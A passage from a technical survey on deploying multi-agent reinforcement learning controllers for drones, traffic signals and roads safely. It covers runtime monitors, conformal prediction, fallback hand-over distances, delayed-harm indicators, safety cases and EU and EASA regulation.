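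For traffic signals, *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes somewhat closer to real deployment. It compares the learned team with the timing plans of a real seven-junction corridor, run on an emulation of the signal controllers' software. The learned team performed significantly better at measured traffic volumes, but the test was in simulation. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) relies on the simulator to enforce signal timing rules and safety protocols, so a real installation would need another component to do this.

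### Recognising unfamiliar observations

During the later stages, a monitor compares each observation with those from training. Checking each number separately is not enough. Suppose drones in training flew fast when far apart and slowly when close, so that distance and closing speed have a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$. Let $x$ and $y$ be the distance and closing speed, in standard deviations from their averages. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the combination is:

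$$d = \sqrt{\frac{x^2 - 2\rho xy + y^2}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

Two drones that are far apart and closing fast ($x = 2$, $y = 2$) score 2.1. Two that are near each other and closing equally fast ($x = -2$, $y = 2$) score 8.9, even though neither $x$ nor $y$ is extreme on its own.

The alarm threshold has to be strict because five drones make 1,000 checks in a 200-step mission. If 1% of normal observations exceed the threshold, an ordinary mission averages ten false alarms. Limiting false alarms to one per hundred missions requires a rate of one in 100,000 checks, and engineers need several hundred thousand normal observations to set such a threshold. Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response.

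A monitor on each drone can miss an unfamiliar combination of observations across the team if each drone's own observation is familiar. A familiar observation may also come just before a known type of failure. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching example, suggests using the critic's estimate of future reward as a confidence signal for the supervising controller. Relying on that estimate alone is risky because critics can overestimate the value of unfamiliar states.

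### Predicting a broken rule

A monitor automaton reports a violation only after it has happened. A predictive monitor simulates the next few seconds from the system's current state and checks the temporal-logic rule on the predicted run. If the rule concerns the order of events, the check must also start from the automaton's current state, because earlier events can limit what is allowed next. For example, a drone under a low-battery restriction has fewer permitted actions.

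The monitor also has to allow for prediction errors. Suppose vehicles must stay 5 metres apart, and the monitor predicts a smallest gap of 9 metres over the next 5 seconds. Engineers have checked its predictions in 99 earlier missions and found that it never overestimated the gap by more than 3 metres. Subtracting those 3 metres leaves 6, so the team can continue. If the predicted gap falls to 7.5 metres, only 4.5 metres remain, so the monitor hands control to the fallback.

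This method is called conformal prediction. If the next mission is comparable to the 99 earlier ones, there is at least a 99% chance that its largest overestimate will also be within 3 metres. The guarantee no longer holds if the surroundings change, so engineers also need the monitor for unfamiliar observations.

### Handing over in time

A fallback is usually a simpler controller that engineers can test thoroughly. It might brake, hover or return to fixed signal timings. Suppose it needs 3 seconds to make two vehicles safe, and they are closing at 20 metres per second. The hand-over must start at least

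$$20 \times 3 = 60 \text{ metres}$$

before contact. This assumes that the vehicles keep closing at full speed for all 3 seconds. If they slowed evenly to a stop, they would cover only 30 metres, but the operator should not rely on that unless the brakes respond immediately.

The monitor adds its own delay. If it checks every 0.5 seconds and waits for two alarms in a row, up to 1 second can pass before the fallback starts, which raises the distance to 80 metres. If the measured speed may also be 10% too low and the vehicles must stay 5 metres apart, the distance becomes

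$$22 \times 4 + 5 = 93 \text{ metres}.$$

Vehicles with a sensor range of 70 metres could not use this fallback at 20 metres per second. They would have to limit their measured closing speed to about 14.8 metres per second. The predictive monitor must also look at least 4 seconds ahead.

Engineers should test the fallback from the states in which it will take over, including high speeds and awkward positions. Stopping is not always safe, since a drone may be above a road and a power grid cannot simply be switched off. The team should regain control only after conditions have been normal for some time, or control may switch back and forth between the team and the fallback.

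### When only one agent falls back

A fallback that is safe for one agent can endanger its teammates. Suppose two cars are driving 15 metres apart at 20 metres per second. The front car switches to its fallback and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, stopping after 50 metres. The rear car brakes equally hard but takes 1 second to react, so it needs 70 metres to stop. It has only 65, so it hits the front car. If a radio message cuts the reaction time to 0.3 seconds, the rear car stops after 56 metres, 9 metres behind the front car.

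The message may be lost, so the fallback should not depend on it. If the road ahead is clear, the front car could brake at 2 metres per second squared, which gives the rear car enough time to react without a message. Engineers can also train each agent with teammates that switch to the fallback at random moments.

Alternatively, all agents can fall back together. This avoids a mixture of old and new behaviour, but it becomes impractical for large teams. If each agent independently triggers a fallback in 2% of missions, a team of five is interrupted in about 10% of missions and a team of 67 in 74%. Large teams therefore need to be divided into smaller groups that fall back together, such as all vehicles within braking distance of one another.

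The Interstate 24 system shows how partial overrides affect neighbours. The system, described by Zhang and colleagues, processes the signs from the downstream end. When a rule corrects a limit to match the actual traffic speed, the next controller upstream receives the corrected value and can adapt. The system corrects for the legal maximum only after all the controllers have chosen. Under the published formulas, one sign could drop from 60 to 55 mph while the next sign upstream still shows 70, which exceeds the permitted difference of 10 mph. The traffic centre's software checks the limits again before posting them, which may catch such cases.

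### Harm that appears weeks later

A drone collision is visible at once, but other harm takes longer to appear. A grid controller that switches equipment too often may wear it out over months, and a change in speed limits may alter the crash rate too little to notice in a week. By then, the controller has taken so many actions that nobody can tell which ones caused the harm. The Interstate 24 team, for example, makes about 5.8 million decisions a month on a road with a few dozen recorded crashes.

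If a road has 18.4 crashes a month and a new controller raises this by 20%, it takes about five and a half months for the expected number of extra crashes to reach twice the standard deviation of the total count at the old rate, even if that rate is known exactly. A delay between action and harm makes the increase take even longer to detect. If wear takes six weeks to cause a fault, a four-week trial will contain no wear faults caused by the new controller.

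The crash figures from Interstate 24 show how hard the evidence is to interpret. Zhang and colleagues compared the year before the variable speed limits began with the year after:

| Crashes per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Signs showing a reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| Signs showing the normal maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 |

For the earlier year, the first row counts crashes at times when the signs would have shown a reduced limit. The researchers report a 26% reduction in the crash rate, which appears to be the 14% fall in the first row plus the 12% rise in the second. The total hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier incident, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. The researchers call these figures preliminary. They provide little evidence about the learned team, because it controlled the signs for less than a third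 of the second year, after the rule-based controller.

Operators need early indicators of harm, such as hard braking, near misses or equipment temperature. An indicator is useful only if a change in it predicts a change in the harm. Suppose drivers brake hard 40,000 times a month and one in 2,000 of these events leads to a crash, which gives 20 crashes. A new controller halves hard braking to 20,000 events, but the remaining ones happen at higher speeds and one in 800 leads to a crash, so crashes rise to 25 a month even though the indicator has improved.

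Engineers can validate an indicator in three steps. First, they check whether it rose before the harm did in old records from sites or months that they did not use to choose it. Next, they check whether the indicator and the later harm moved in the same direction after past changes of controller. During the release, they keep comparing the two as the late outcomes arrive. The indicator is best left out of the training reward, because a team that learns to reduce hard braking directly may do so without making the road safer.

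The indicator also needs to be measured independently of the controllers' own sensors. When Zhang and colleagues judged warnings with the same roadside radar that feeds the controllers, the team appeared to warn 98.0% of the drivers who needed it. With detailed camera data, the figure was 88.6%. The radar averages speeds over time and across lanes, so it missed some of the slow traffic.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

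A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for machine-learning components to reinforcement learning. It builds the argument iteratively, and its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding.

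Suppose an operator wants to claim that five drones will collide in fewer than 0.1% of missions over an approved area, in wind below 8 metres per second. The argument could have four parts:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The policies propose an unsafe action in at most 2% of missions | Simulation, hardware tests and shadow flights |
| The safety filter misses at most 1% of these actions | A proof of the filter's rule, and tests with deliberate faults |
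| The fallback takes over in time outside the approved conditions | Tests of the monitors and the hand-over distance |
| The evidence applies to the drones in service | Fixed software versions, with new tests after every change |

If every unsafe action that the filter misses causes a collision, the first two claims give a collision rate of

$$0.02 \times 0.01 = 0.02\%,$$

which is well below the limit. The weakest link is the assumption that the policies and the filter fail independently. Both use the same position signal. If that signal is badly wrong in 0.1% of missions, the policy may fly towards a teammate while the filter calculates that the way is clear. If each such mission ends in a collision, the total rises to 0.12% and the claim fails.

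A separate distance sensor for the filter would fix this, but more simulated missions with a correct position signal would not. If the sensor prevented nine in ten of these collisions, the total would fall to 0.03%. The teaching example from air traffic control has a similar weak point, and it lists the quality of live surveillance data as a critical dependency. It also keeps the policy frozen during the trial. A policy that continued to learn would soon differ from the one the evidence describes.

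### EU rules for safety components

The EU AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record keeping, human oversight and robustness. Under Annex III, high-risk systems include AI systems intended as safety components in managing road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amends the Act and moves the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI systems in products covered by the EU product-safety laws in Annex I.

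The amendment also changes what counts as a safety component. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only to optimise non-safety aspects of performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A learned traffic-signal controller should count as a safety component if a fault could give two crossing roads a green light, even if its supplier describes it as a way to reduce delays. If separate fixed hardware makes that fault impossible, the supplier could argue that the controller is only an optimiser. A regulator might answer that bad timings can still cause crashes, for instance by leaving pedestrians too little time to cross. The safety case would then have to cover those failures too.

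Systems in service before these dates are subject to the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment does not specify whether retraining a policy is a significant change, so operators who plan to retrain should settle this with the regulator early.

Suppliers may test Annex III systems in real conditions before release, under a testing plan. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin.

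### Aviation and road rules

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft, road vehicles or, since the amendment, machinery, but the rules for each sector must take account of the Act's high-risk requirements. Article 109 of the *EU AI Act* makes this a requirement for AI safety components under the vehicle safety regulation. Member states may also allow real-world tests of such products, but only under a plan that the supplier agrees with the responsible authority.

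Aviation has the most detailed guidance on learned components, though much of it is still in draft. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), sorts AI systems by how much they do without people. Level 1 systems assist a person, as in the advice stage. Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The agency warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and tells authorities to ask whether that person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. It is not realistic, for example, to expect a supervisor to understand five drones and take over within 3 seconds.

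In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes a planned second proposal that would add them to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's technical guidance first covered reinforcement learning in a June 2026 draft, which also covers Level 3 systems. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August. Until EASA completes this work, suppliers of learned drone controllers can work from the draft but cannot demonstrate compliance with a settled standard.
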